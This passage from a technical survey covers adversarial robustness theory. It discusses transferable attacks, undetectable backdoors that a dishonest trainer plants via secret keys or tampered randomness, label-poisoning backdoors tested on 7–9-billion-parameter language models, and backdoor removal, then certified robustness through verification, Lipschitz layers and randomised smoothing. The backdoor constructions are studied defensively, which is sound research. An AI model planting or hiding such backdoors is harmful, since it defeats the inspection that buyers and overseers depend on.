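More recent work drops the limit on how much the attacker may change an input. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), the attacker submits a batch of arbitrary inputs, and the defender labels them and may flag suspicious ones. A transferable attack makes every defender with limited computing power mislabel many of its inputs while flagging its inputs about as often as natural ones. A defence is a published model with a flagging rule such that every attacker with limited computing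 power either causes few errors or noticeably changes the flagging rate.

They proved that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has at least one of the two, if the winning side may use about the square of the other side's computing power. For example, it might use 10²⁰ operations against opponents limited to well under 10¹⁰. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proved a version with a third possibility, a watermark that lets a model's creator prove ownership. It also proved that tasks of bounded VC dimension have defences against all attackers.

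The proof treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a modest number of programs. If the attackers' strategy wins, it is a transferable attack, and if the defenders' strategy wins, it becomes part of a rule that flags inputs where the strategy's label differs from the published model's. A disagreement indicates an error only if each input has a single correct label, so the proof does not cover tasks with many acceptable answers.

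The guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, the attack only has to cause errors on 10% of its inputs and keep flag rates within 1% of the natural rate. The alternative is a defence against which every attack either causes at most 25% errors or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.005%. Detecting such a small shift could take hundreds of millions of inputs.

Cryptography can also help the attacker. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. Suppose each natural input contains a public key, a bit y and an encryption of y, and the label is the encrypted bit. A classifier can easily learn this task by copying the readable bit. The attacker replaces that bit with a random bit, which changes the input by at most one bit. Efficient defenders cannot decrypt the label, so they are wrong about half the time, and they cannot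 tell that anything has changed. Gluch and colleagues also show how to attach an encrypted part to any task so that the new task has a transferable attack.

Their result for tasks with many valid answers shows that computation after the input arrives can help a defender. In their task, each question gives a point in a long step-by-step computation, sometimes encrypted to hide how far along it is, and a valid answer must give a later point. An attacker feeds a published model its own answers until it can go no further, then submits the last question in encrypted form. This attack defeats every published model with the given training budget. A defender can withstand it by continuing the computation after seeing the question, which takes about the square root of that budget. The defence does not use the trained model at that stage, so it is more like a separate calculation than a language model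 reasoning for longer.

### Uninformative gradients

An attack can fail for a reason unrelated to cryptographic hardness. For example, if a linear classifier outputs only its label, that output is constant on each side of the decision boundary. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, so a gradient step leaves the input unchanged. An attacker who knows the weights can still compute the best change directly from them.

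An attacker who sees only labels can start by recovering the weights. They find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval between two inputs with different labels. They then shift one coordinate at a time and measure how far the crossing point moves, which gives the weights up to a common factor. With 10,000 coordinates and 20 queries for each, this takes about 200,000 queries.

A secure signature scheme protects against every efficient algorithm, including ones that ignore gradients, while misleading gradients protect only against algorithms that rely on them. Better attacks have since broken many defences based on misleading gradients. Bubeck and colleagues mention a related case, in which networks trained against one-step attacks can resist those attacks but still fail against attacks that take several steps. We therefore can't conclude from a failed attack that finding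 adversarial examples is hard without a separate argument, such as a reduction from a problem believed to be hard.

### What a natural task would need

Garg and colleagues emphasise that their theorem shows only that some suitable task exists, and they leave open whether the same is possible for image classification. Gluch and colleagues later gave tasks with explicit transferable attacks, and these tasks also rely on encryption. In all these cases, the cryptography is deliberately built into the data.

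For photographs to have the same property, finding a harmful change would have to be hard for typical images, not just a few contrived ones, even for an attacker who knows the network. One way to achieve this would be to find a feature shared by all natural images that a classifier can check quickly and an attacker cannot restore after altering the image. Nobody has identified such a feature in ordinary pixels.

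There is also a reason to doubt that it exists. Signatures depend on validity being all-or-nothing. A signature with one wrong bit is normally as invalid as a random string, so a forger cannot tell whether they are getting closer. But a neural network's score usually changes gradually, so an attacker who has lowered it halfway to the boundary knows they are making progress. The search can still fail, because there can be many points where it gets stuck.

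Cameras could supply the missing feature by signing each photograph, and a classifier could then reject altered files. This would be useful, but it would authenticate the file without making the network robust. An attacker could put a sticker on a traffic sign, or photograph a print of an altered picture, and the camera would sign the resulting photograph.

Garg and colleagues suggest looking for less demanding proofs that cover only efficient attackers, because some trained networks seem to resist known attacks at sizes where nobody can prove that adversarial examples are absent. Such a proof would require a hardness assumption about the network itself, and nobody has found a plausible one for ordinary image classifiers. Robust learners such as the one by Lange and colleagues don't need this assumption, because their guarantees hold against attackers with any amount of computing time.

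The attack game also makes false claims of computational robustness easy to refute. Anyone who can break a classifier can prove it by playing the game, since drawing test inputs and checking the results is fast. But even a correct proof of robustness would apply only to attackers who lack the secret, and a dishonest developer could use such a secret to hide a backdoor in a model.

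## What inspection of a finished model can establish

A buyer who wants to know whether a model trained by someone else has adversarial examples can test it on many inputs, attack it and perhaps read all its weights. If the trainer was dishonest, even all of this may not be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a trainer can keep a secret key for changing a model's answers, and that no efficient examiner can tell such a model from an honestly trained one.

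### Backdoors that need a key

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms. The first takes the place of normal training and produces a classifier together with a secret key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable if efficient algorithms can distinguish its classifiers from normally trained ones with only a negligible advantage over guessing. The result depends on whether the examiner sees only the model's answers ("black-box" access) or also its weights ("white-box" access):

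| | Examiner sees answers | Examiner sees weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or graph problems are hard |
| Can an observer copy the backdoor? | No | Yes, after seeing one input before and after the change |

The black-box construction adds a check that treats part of every input as a digital signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that another bit of the input specifies. Otherwise it answers as before.

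For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. A trainer could use the lowest binary digit of 513 of them, one for the desired answer and 512 for the signature. Activating the backdoor changes each of these values by at most one brightness step out of 255, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 typically allow changes of up to eight steps. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, even by reading the altered model's code. But the code may reveal that the model checks signatures, because the construction is not designed to hide this.

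The white-box construction does hide the backdoor, but it covers far fewer models. In its main version, hidden neuron i computes

cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ),

where the weights gᵢ and the offset bᵢ are random and training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers so that adding one secret vector to any input shifts every neuron by about half a period. This reverses the sign of every neuron, and therefore of the score. Distinguishing these numbers from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The trainer can run exactly the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random number generator.

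Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that one can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. An examiner with the weights could notice this, since the gradient is zero for every loss function.

### What passing every test would show

Suppose a training algorithm always produces networks without adversarial examples. Adding the signature backdoor to such a network gives every input an adversarial example, so robust accuracy falls from its maximum to zero. Without the key, no efficient attacker can find any of these examples or distinguish the backdoored network from the original by querying them. A network can therefore withstand every feasible attack made without the key and still have a robust accuracy of zero. Garg and colleagues also used signatures, but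 to prevent every efficient attacker from finding adversarial examples, whereas the trainer here can find them with the key.

The conclusion is less certain when the examiner can see the weights. If a robust training algorithm had a white-box undetectable backdoor, no efficient inspection could confirm that its networks were robust. But the lattice construction is not an example of this. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key holder. The same attack must also work on the clean networks, or it would reveal the backdoor, so the clean networks are not robust against it either. A 2024 extension to other networks uses obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable, but even its honest models must contain obfuscated programs.

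### Knowledge that leaves no trace in the weights

Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that even an examiner with unlimited computing power can barely detect. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random m × n matrix A, with m < n. The inputs must be whole numbers, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

The trainer first picks a random vector z of +1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore barely changes the network's output. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, a typical choice of z gives entries of Az of about 100, and the best known efficient method for finding a better z gets them down to about 10. Ignoring constants, the trainer gets about 10⁻²⁸. (Ordinary computer arithmetic would limit this to roughly 10⁻¹⁴.)

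An honestly drawn matrix almost always has such vectors too, but nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer differs only in knowing one, which is why the weights reveal so little. A test can still detect the dishonest trainer's matrix with an advantage of about √(m/n), or 10% in this example.

These pairs are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, because the inputs differ while the outputs stay almost the same. How harmful they are depends on how the inputs are encoded. In a photograph with 256 brightness levels, z changes each value by only one step, which a good model should ignore. The vector could also serve as proof of who trained the model.

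### Backdoors planted through labels

The trainer in these constructions controls the random numbers or the network itself. An attacker who can only add mislabelled training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose secret rule for recognising a trigger enters training only through the labels. Training must learn this rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

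Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when recovering the key was a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, and obtaining them may be the hardest part in practice.

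### Models built to be checked

Undetectable backdoors do not rule out certificates, because a checker can reject models it cannot analyse. Suppose an efficient checker reads the weights and never approves an input that has an adversarial example. If a training algorithm has a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every input, the checker must reject every input to the backdoored models. It must also reject nearly every input to the clean models, however robust they are, because otherwise its decisions would distinguish the two. A useful checker therefore needs models whose structure makes such a backdoor impossible.

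*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives an algorithm that produces models of this kind. A halfspace is a linear classifier with two labels. The input distribution must be equally spread in every direction, have tails at least as thin as a normal distribution's, and be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a cube meet these conditions after suitable scaling.

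The fastest known methods for learning halfspaces from noisy labels return the sign of a polynomial instead of a halfspace, and small changes to the input can easily flip that sign. For example, the sign of the product of 100 normally distributed coordinates flips whenever one coordinate crosses zero, so a change of length 0.01 can flip it on about 55% of inputs, compared with 0.8% for a single halfspace through the origin.

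Lange and Vasilyan restrict the polynomial so that random noise rarely changes its label, then add a correction step. The final classifier switches the polynomial's label for an input if too many noisy copies of that input get the other label. The noise has a standard deviation of 10r in each coordinate, where r is the largest change allowed to an input. Moving the input by r shifts the share of copies with either label by at most four percentage points. If fewer than 10% of the copies around x get a different label from x, then fewer than 14% of the copies around any x′ within r of x get that other label, so the final classifier gives x and x′ the same label.

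Noise tests are poor evidence about an ordinary network, but they work here because the classifier uses the noisy copies to choose its answer. The buyer's verifier does the following:

1. It rebuilds the classifier from the parameters that the trainer supplies, and rejects the model if the two do not match.
2. It estimates how many noisy copies of the input disagree with the polynomial's label, and rejects the input if there are too many.
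3. It rejects inputs close to the borders between four regions where the classifier uses different thresholds.

If every efficient randomised algorithm has an efficient deterministic equivalent (P = BPP), this verifier never approves an input whose label an allowed change could flip. Without that assumption, buyers can assemble the classifier themselves from the trainer's parameters and get the same guarantee with a small chance of failure. If the trainer was honest, the verifier approves all but a share of order r + ε of inputs, where ε is, up to a constant factor, the amount by which the classifier's error may exceed that of the best halfspace. Buyers still have to trust or test the model's accuracy.

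Both training and verification take about d^(1/ε²) steps for inputs with d coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, so even checking a single input is as impractical as running Lange and colleagues' learner for Gaussian data. The theorem shows that a buyer can verify robustness without trusting the trainer, but only for this simple kind of problem.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

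A backdoor can also help an honest owner to recognise stolen copies of a model. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch and colleagues proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of the following, where e is the ordinary error rate:

- **A watermark.** The owner publishes an accurate model and keeps a secret batch of test questions that look like natural inputs. Anyone with limited computing power who has the model gets more than 2e of them wrong, but someone with the owner's resources who trains independently can keep the error within 2e.
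- **An adversarial defence.** The defender publishes an accurate model and either detects an attacker's batch or makes errors on at most 7e of it, without raising false alarms on natural inputs.
- **A transferable attack.** The attacker produces a batch that looks natural but makes every defender with given resources err on more than 2e of it.

As before, the questions can be any inputs. If learning takes at most S computing steps, the watermark or defence uses about S steps and works against opponents limited to somewhat fewer than √S steps. The transferable attack uses S steps and works against defenders limited to S steps.

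The proof uses a zero-sum game, as does the proof for attacks and defences alone, but here the players are someone who plants a watermark and someone who tries to remove it. If the remover has the better strategy, a defender can use it to check incoming questions. If the planter has the better strategy, the planter's secret questions fool every opponent with limited resources. Those questions are a watermark if someone with S steps can answer them, and a transferable attack if not. The proof gives no practical way to tell which case applies to a given task. More than one can apply, and Głuch and colleagues give a simple task that has both a watermark and a defence.

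They also show that an attacker can win with fewer resources than the defender. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the inputs and their labels are encrypted in a way that still allows computation on them. With a target error e of 1%, the attacker learns the line approximately, picks points near it and submits them encrypted. A defender with resources of order 1/e², against the attacker's 1/e, still has an error of about 0.1% on natural inputs. Nearly all of that error lies close to the line, so the defender gets about 10% of the encrypted points wrong. The attacker encrypts only half of the batch, to match the natural data, so the total error is about 5%, well above the 2% allowed. The encryption prevents the defender from noticing that the points are unusually close to the line.

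Transferable attacks require some computational hardness. Głuch and colleagues proved that any task with such an attack yields two distributions that differ greatly but that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Such a pair resembles a basic building block of cryptography, except that sampling from the distributions may require access to the task's data.

Gluch and colleagues showed in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that a quadratic gap in computing power makes the watermark unnecessary as a separate case. The watermark's secret questions already fool every defender with less than about the square root of the owner's computing power, so they can serve as a transferable attack. But extra computing power does not always make attacks transferable. In their task with many valid answers, no single attack defeats every defender when the gap is slightly below quadratic,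 although attackers can defeat every published model. Whether the same can happen in classification is an open question.

Because the gap is quadratic, resisting attackers with 10¹⁸ operations could take the defender about 10³⁶, far more than any training run so far has used. A fast chip can perform 10¹⁸ operations in under an hour.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that query the model and produce new answers that are essentially the same whichever accurate model the trainer supplied. The methods' only assumption about the model is that it is accurate, which the buyer can test on fresh labelled data. They also need assumptions about the data, and the paper proves that no such method can work for every data distribution.

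Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, and inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. To estimate the output at x, the buyer picks two random points on a line through x, runs the model on them and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to x. The buyer repeats this several times and takes the median. Each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed over the region, so errors that the trainer planted around x have little effect. The number of queries does not depend on the number of coordinates, n.

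Extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of up to 20n. For an answer within 0.1 of the truth in n = 100 dimensions, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a better method that uses some labelled data reduces the factor's growth to about n^(9/10). For polynomials of degree k, the factor is of order (nk²)ᵏ, which is about 700 million for n = 100 and k = 3, ignoring constants.

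Another method applies to random bit strings whose labels depend mainly on a limited number of parities, each with a substantial weight. Such labels include those given by decision trees whose depth is at most the logarithm of the number of bits. The buyer queries the model to find out which parities matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled data. The buyer would find the same important parities in any sufficiently accurate model, so the trainer has almost no influence on the result. The method takes polynomial time for these decision trees, while researchers conjecture that learning them from random examples alone takes longer than polynomial time. The cleaned model may still have adversarial examples, but the trainer cannot choose them.

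The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, which averages the model's outputs over random points around each input. This gives nearby inputs similar answers, whatever the model, and it preserves accuracy if the correct output varies smoothly. But a trainer who knows the averaging radius can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. A trainer can also corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so the averaged answer there is stable but wrong. The newer methods avoid this by querying the model far from the input, but their assumptions are much too simple for photographs. Photographs are not evenly spread over a convex region, and nobody has shown that their labels are close to a low-degree polynomial.

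## Certificates for particular networks

A certificate is a proof that a network's answer on one input stays the same under every change in a stated perturbation set. Someone who can read the network's weights can sometimes produce one. The proof holds regardless of who trained the network or what attacks people invent later, so even a trainer with a secret key cannot find a change in the set that alters the answer.

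Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen attack size. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Researchers can get certificates by running a verification program on a finished network or by designing the network so that each answer comes with one.

### Exact verification

A ReLU neuron either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons pass on their input, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find its lowest score on the inputs that produce this pattern. An exact verifier can check the patterns one by one, but n neurons have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. A neuron adds to this number only if some allowed changes to the input switch it on and others switch it off, so the amount of computation depends on how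 many of these "unstable" neurons there are.

As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof encodes logic puzzles as networks. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, every variable is 0 or 1, and the task is to satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". That clause fails only if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron

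ReLU(c − a − b)

therefore outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. With one neuron of this kind for each clause, the total is zero exactly when all the clauses hold. An attacker might cheat with fractions, so the network needs two more neurons for each variable to compute ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Finding an input that makes both totals zero then means solving the puzzle.

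Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on such networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, which used puzzles with up to 100 variables to test verifiers. If P ≠ NP, every exact verifier needs more than polynomial time in the worst case, but nobody would train a network like these puzzle networks to classify photographs.

### A two-neuron example

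Faster verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain the score, but that may be too wide. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

The input is (0, 0), where the score is 2.5, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 1. The label changes if the score becomes negative.

Interval propagation, the simplest method, tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The score therefore lies between −1.5 and 2.5. This range includes negative numbers, so the method gives no certificate.

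In fact the score never falls below 0.5. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1, and the second only if x₂ = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 on the same input. Interval propagation misses this because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line. For t between −2 and 2, ReLU(t) is at most (t + 2)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

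h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the guaranteed minimum rises from −1.5 to −0.5. This is closer to the truth but still not enough.

The verifier can now split the problem into cases, a technique called branch and bound. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first neuron is off and the score is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the linear bound still gives only −0.5, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 2x₁ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and both are at most 2. The score is therefore at least 0.5 in every case, which proves that no allowed change alters the label.

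### Limits of bound propagation

The errors of interval propagation can multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a layer rotates its two inputs by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square that contains the rotated square is √2 times as wide, so interval propagation widens the range by that factor. Eight such rotations bring every point back to where it started, but the computed range is 16 times too wide. Computing the intervals more precisely would not help, because the method can represent only upright boxes.

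In the two-neuron example, the line (t + 2)/2 and the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t enclose the smallest convex region containing the ReLU's graph. Any method that puts a convex region around each neuron separately therefore gets a minimum of −0.5 at best, even with unlimited computing time. A better bound requires splitting cases or considering several neurons jointly.

Verifiers can overcome these limits of the methods with more computation. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combined linear bounds with branch and bound and with extra constraints that involve several neurons. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which ran one attack and then computed linear bounds without splitting, found only 544 proofs.

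Most of these problems are much easier than certifying a modern image classifier. Nearly a third involve sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. One benchmark uses vision transformers to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, but these networks have at most 76,000 parameters, and the attacker may change each colour value by only one brightness step. The largest image classifier has 138 million parameters but appears in only 18 problems, some of which allow changes to only one pixel.

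### Networks trained for verification

Including the computed bounds in the training loss can make a network easier to verify. For one of the competition's benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. With l-infinity changes of up to 2/255, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.04%. With the usual limit of 8/255, it was 35.49%, for a network that classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly.

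At 2/255, a wider network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If both networks were robust on every unresolved image, the wider one would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

Some networks have a known Lipschitz constant, so their robustness can be certified from the gap between their two highest scores, without a verifier. Let m be this gap, and suppose that changing the input by δ changes the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖ in l2 norm. Each score then changes by at most L‖δ‖, so the gap shrinks by at most 2L‖δ‖, and the label cannot change within a distance of m/(2L) from the input. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* derives this radius.

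This bound is too cautious, because both scores cannot move by the full amount at once. If one falls by a and the other rises by b, then a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖², which implies that a + b is at most √2·L‖δ‖. The certified radius is therefore

m / (√2·L).

With m = 1 and L = 1, this gives 0.71 instead of 0.5. Computing it takes a single run of the network.

A large gap doesn't guarantee robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a gap of 10.2, but an l2 change of about 0.07 closed it. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, even though this corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

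### Layers that cannot amplify a change

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, at any depth. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input, are a natural choice for the weights because they preserve lengths.

An ordinary training step leaves an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal. A penalty in the loss can pull the weights back, but only approximately, so the true Lipschitz constant may exceed 1. One can instead compute the matrix from unrestricted parameters θ, for example as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions this is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the optimiser so that each step moves along the set of orthogonal matrices. It approximates this movement to reduce computation and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

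Hu and colleagues also change other parts of the network. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which wastes some of the slope that the Lipschitz constant allows, so they replace some negative values with their absolute values instead. They also avoid attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input. Attention multiplies the input by itself, and like the function x², it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Instead, they combine neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the channels sideways or up and down. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse the sign of its values.

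Restricting L doesn't by itself make the gaps large, so training usually penalizes every example whose gap is below √2·ε, where ε is the desired radius, or uses a modified loss with a similar effect. More data also help. Adding artificially generated images raised the certified accuracy of Hu and colleagues' 256-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at an l2 radius of 36/255. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points, so further gains soon require very large training sets.

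### Layers from stable dynamical systems

*Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* derives suitable layers from the motion of a point that always moves downhill on a convex surface, at a speed equal to the slope. Two such points never move further apart. A layer can imitate a short period h of this motion by computing

x − h·Aᵀ ReLU(Ax + b),

where training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b.

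If h is too large, the step overshoots. With one coordinate, A = 1 and b = 0, a positive input x becomes (1 − h)x. For h = 3 this is −2x, which doubles the distance between two positive inputs. The layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whenever

0 ≤ h ≤ 2/‖A‖²,

and any number of such layers can follow one another without raising the constant. Brau and colleagues report a theorem that networks with layers of this general type can approximate every function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed and bounded region. Bounding the constant in this way therefore doesn't exclude any such function, although training may still fail to find a good one.

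Not every network design based on stable systems gives a certificate. Networks modelled on energy-conserving systems stop the gradient from vanishing during training, but they put no upper limit on how much a change in the input can grow. Other networks imitate systems in which all nearby starting points settle at the same resting point, but this gives a certified radius only if one also knows how close the starting points must be.

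### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can produce certificates for any classifier. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the original classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to this majority vote rather than to the original classifier.

Suppose the original classifier gives label A to a share p > 1/2 of the noisy copies of x. An attacker then moves x by a distance r. We want to find how far p can fall, knowing nothing else about the classifier.

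The noise around the old input and the noise around the new one differ only along the direction of the attack. To make p fall as far as possible, the region with label A should contain the points that are much likelier under the old noise than under the new. These points lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack. If this region has probability p before the attack, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. After the attack, the probability is

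Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ).

It stays above 1/2, and A keeps its majority, as long as r is less than

σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified l2 radius is about 1.16. The flat boundary has exactly this radius, so σ and p alone cannot guarantee a larger one. Smoothing resembles the designs with bounded layers because, for any original classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) is a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

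In practice we have to estimate p by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get label A, we can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. If 10,000 copies all get label A, the radius is 1.6. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and reducing that chance takes more runs of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula based on a local linear approximation of the network, and reports certification almost ten times as fast.

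### Smoothing and the number of pixels

Smoothing is less effective against l-infinity changes. An attacker who changes each of d coordinates by ε moves the input an l2 distance of ε√d, so an l2 radius R covers l-infinity changes only up to R/√d. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 coordinates, the l2 radius of 1.16 becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.021, below the usual benchmark of 8/255, or 0.031. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), this conversion still gives state-of-the-art l-infinity certificates.

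Reaching 8/255 with σ = 0.5 would require a vote share of about 99.975%. With a vote share of 99%, σ would have to be about 0.75. At the same vote share, a photograph with 150,528 colour values would need σ = 5.2. Those values range only from 0 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the picture.

Other kinds of noise do not remove this dependence on d. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average of the d noise values then has standard deviation σ/√d. Consider a classifier that labels an image B if its average brightness exceeds that of x by at least ε/2, and A otherwise. If ε is much larger than σ/√d, nearly all noisy copies of x get label A, but nearly all get label B once an attacker adds ε to every coordinate. A certificate based only on vote shares must also be valid for this classifier, so it cannot cover changes of size ε unless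 σ is at least on the order of ε√d.

For l1 changes, measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, the choice of noise matters more. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares methods on CIFAR-10, including results for networks trained on noisy images. With such training, an earlier method using uniform noise certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3, while two methods using Laplace noise certified at most 60.4% and 7.1% at the same radii.

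### The highest certified accuracies

The l2 results in this table are from Hu and colleagues, and the l-infinity results are from Kaulen's networks. Both describe their results as state of the art. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs, each with one of 200 labels.

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
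| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | l2 | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | l2 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters, far more than any in the verification competition. They can be this large because certifying them requires no search. When Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer network, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on a sample of 400 ImageNet classes rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

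The l2 radii are smaller than they may look. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step out of 255 is an l2 change of about 55/255. The certified accuracy of 81.7% is for a smaller radius than that. The largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table allows every value to change by just under two steps.

### What would limit any certificate

Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy, so the geometric theorems that limit robust accuracy also limit certified accuracy. For example, no method of proof can certify a classifier as both highly accurate and highly robust on the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. But these limits probably don't explain the low certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between its classes that are large enough to allow a classifier that is robust well beyond 8/255.

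Existing networks also seem more robust than anyone can prove. Brau and colleagues cite an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that keeps about 74% accuracy under known attacks, roughly twice the certified accuracy at 8/255. Some of the difference could come from undiscovered attacks, and some from the accuracy that networks lose when trained for certification.

The NP-completeness of exact verification limits only verifiers that must handle arbitrary networks. A network with orthogonal layers avoids this limit because its robustness can be proved from its structure, which bounds its Lipschitz constant. However, Bastounis and colleagues point out that limiting the Lipschitz constant must reduce accuracy in some settings.

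### Can we trust the proofs?

Certificates are theorems about exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in the published software for one kind of Lipschitz network. In one demonstration, the software gave a certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

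The power method, a common way to estimate the norm of a weight matrix, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 32 layers, the radius can be almost 40% too large. Newer methods approach the norm from above, so stopping early makes the radius too small and the certificate remains valid.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Even so, the organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed program, and one from α,β-CROWN, as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample.

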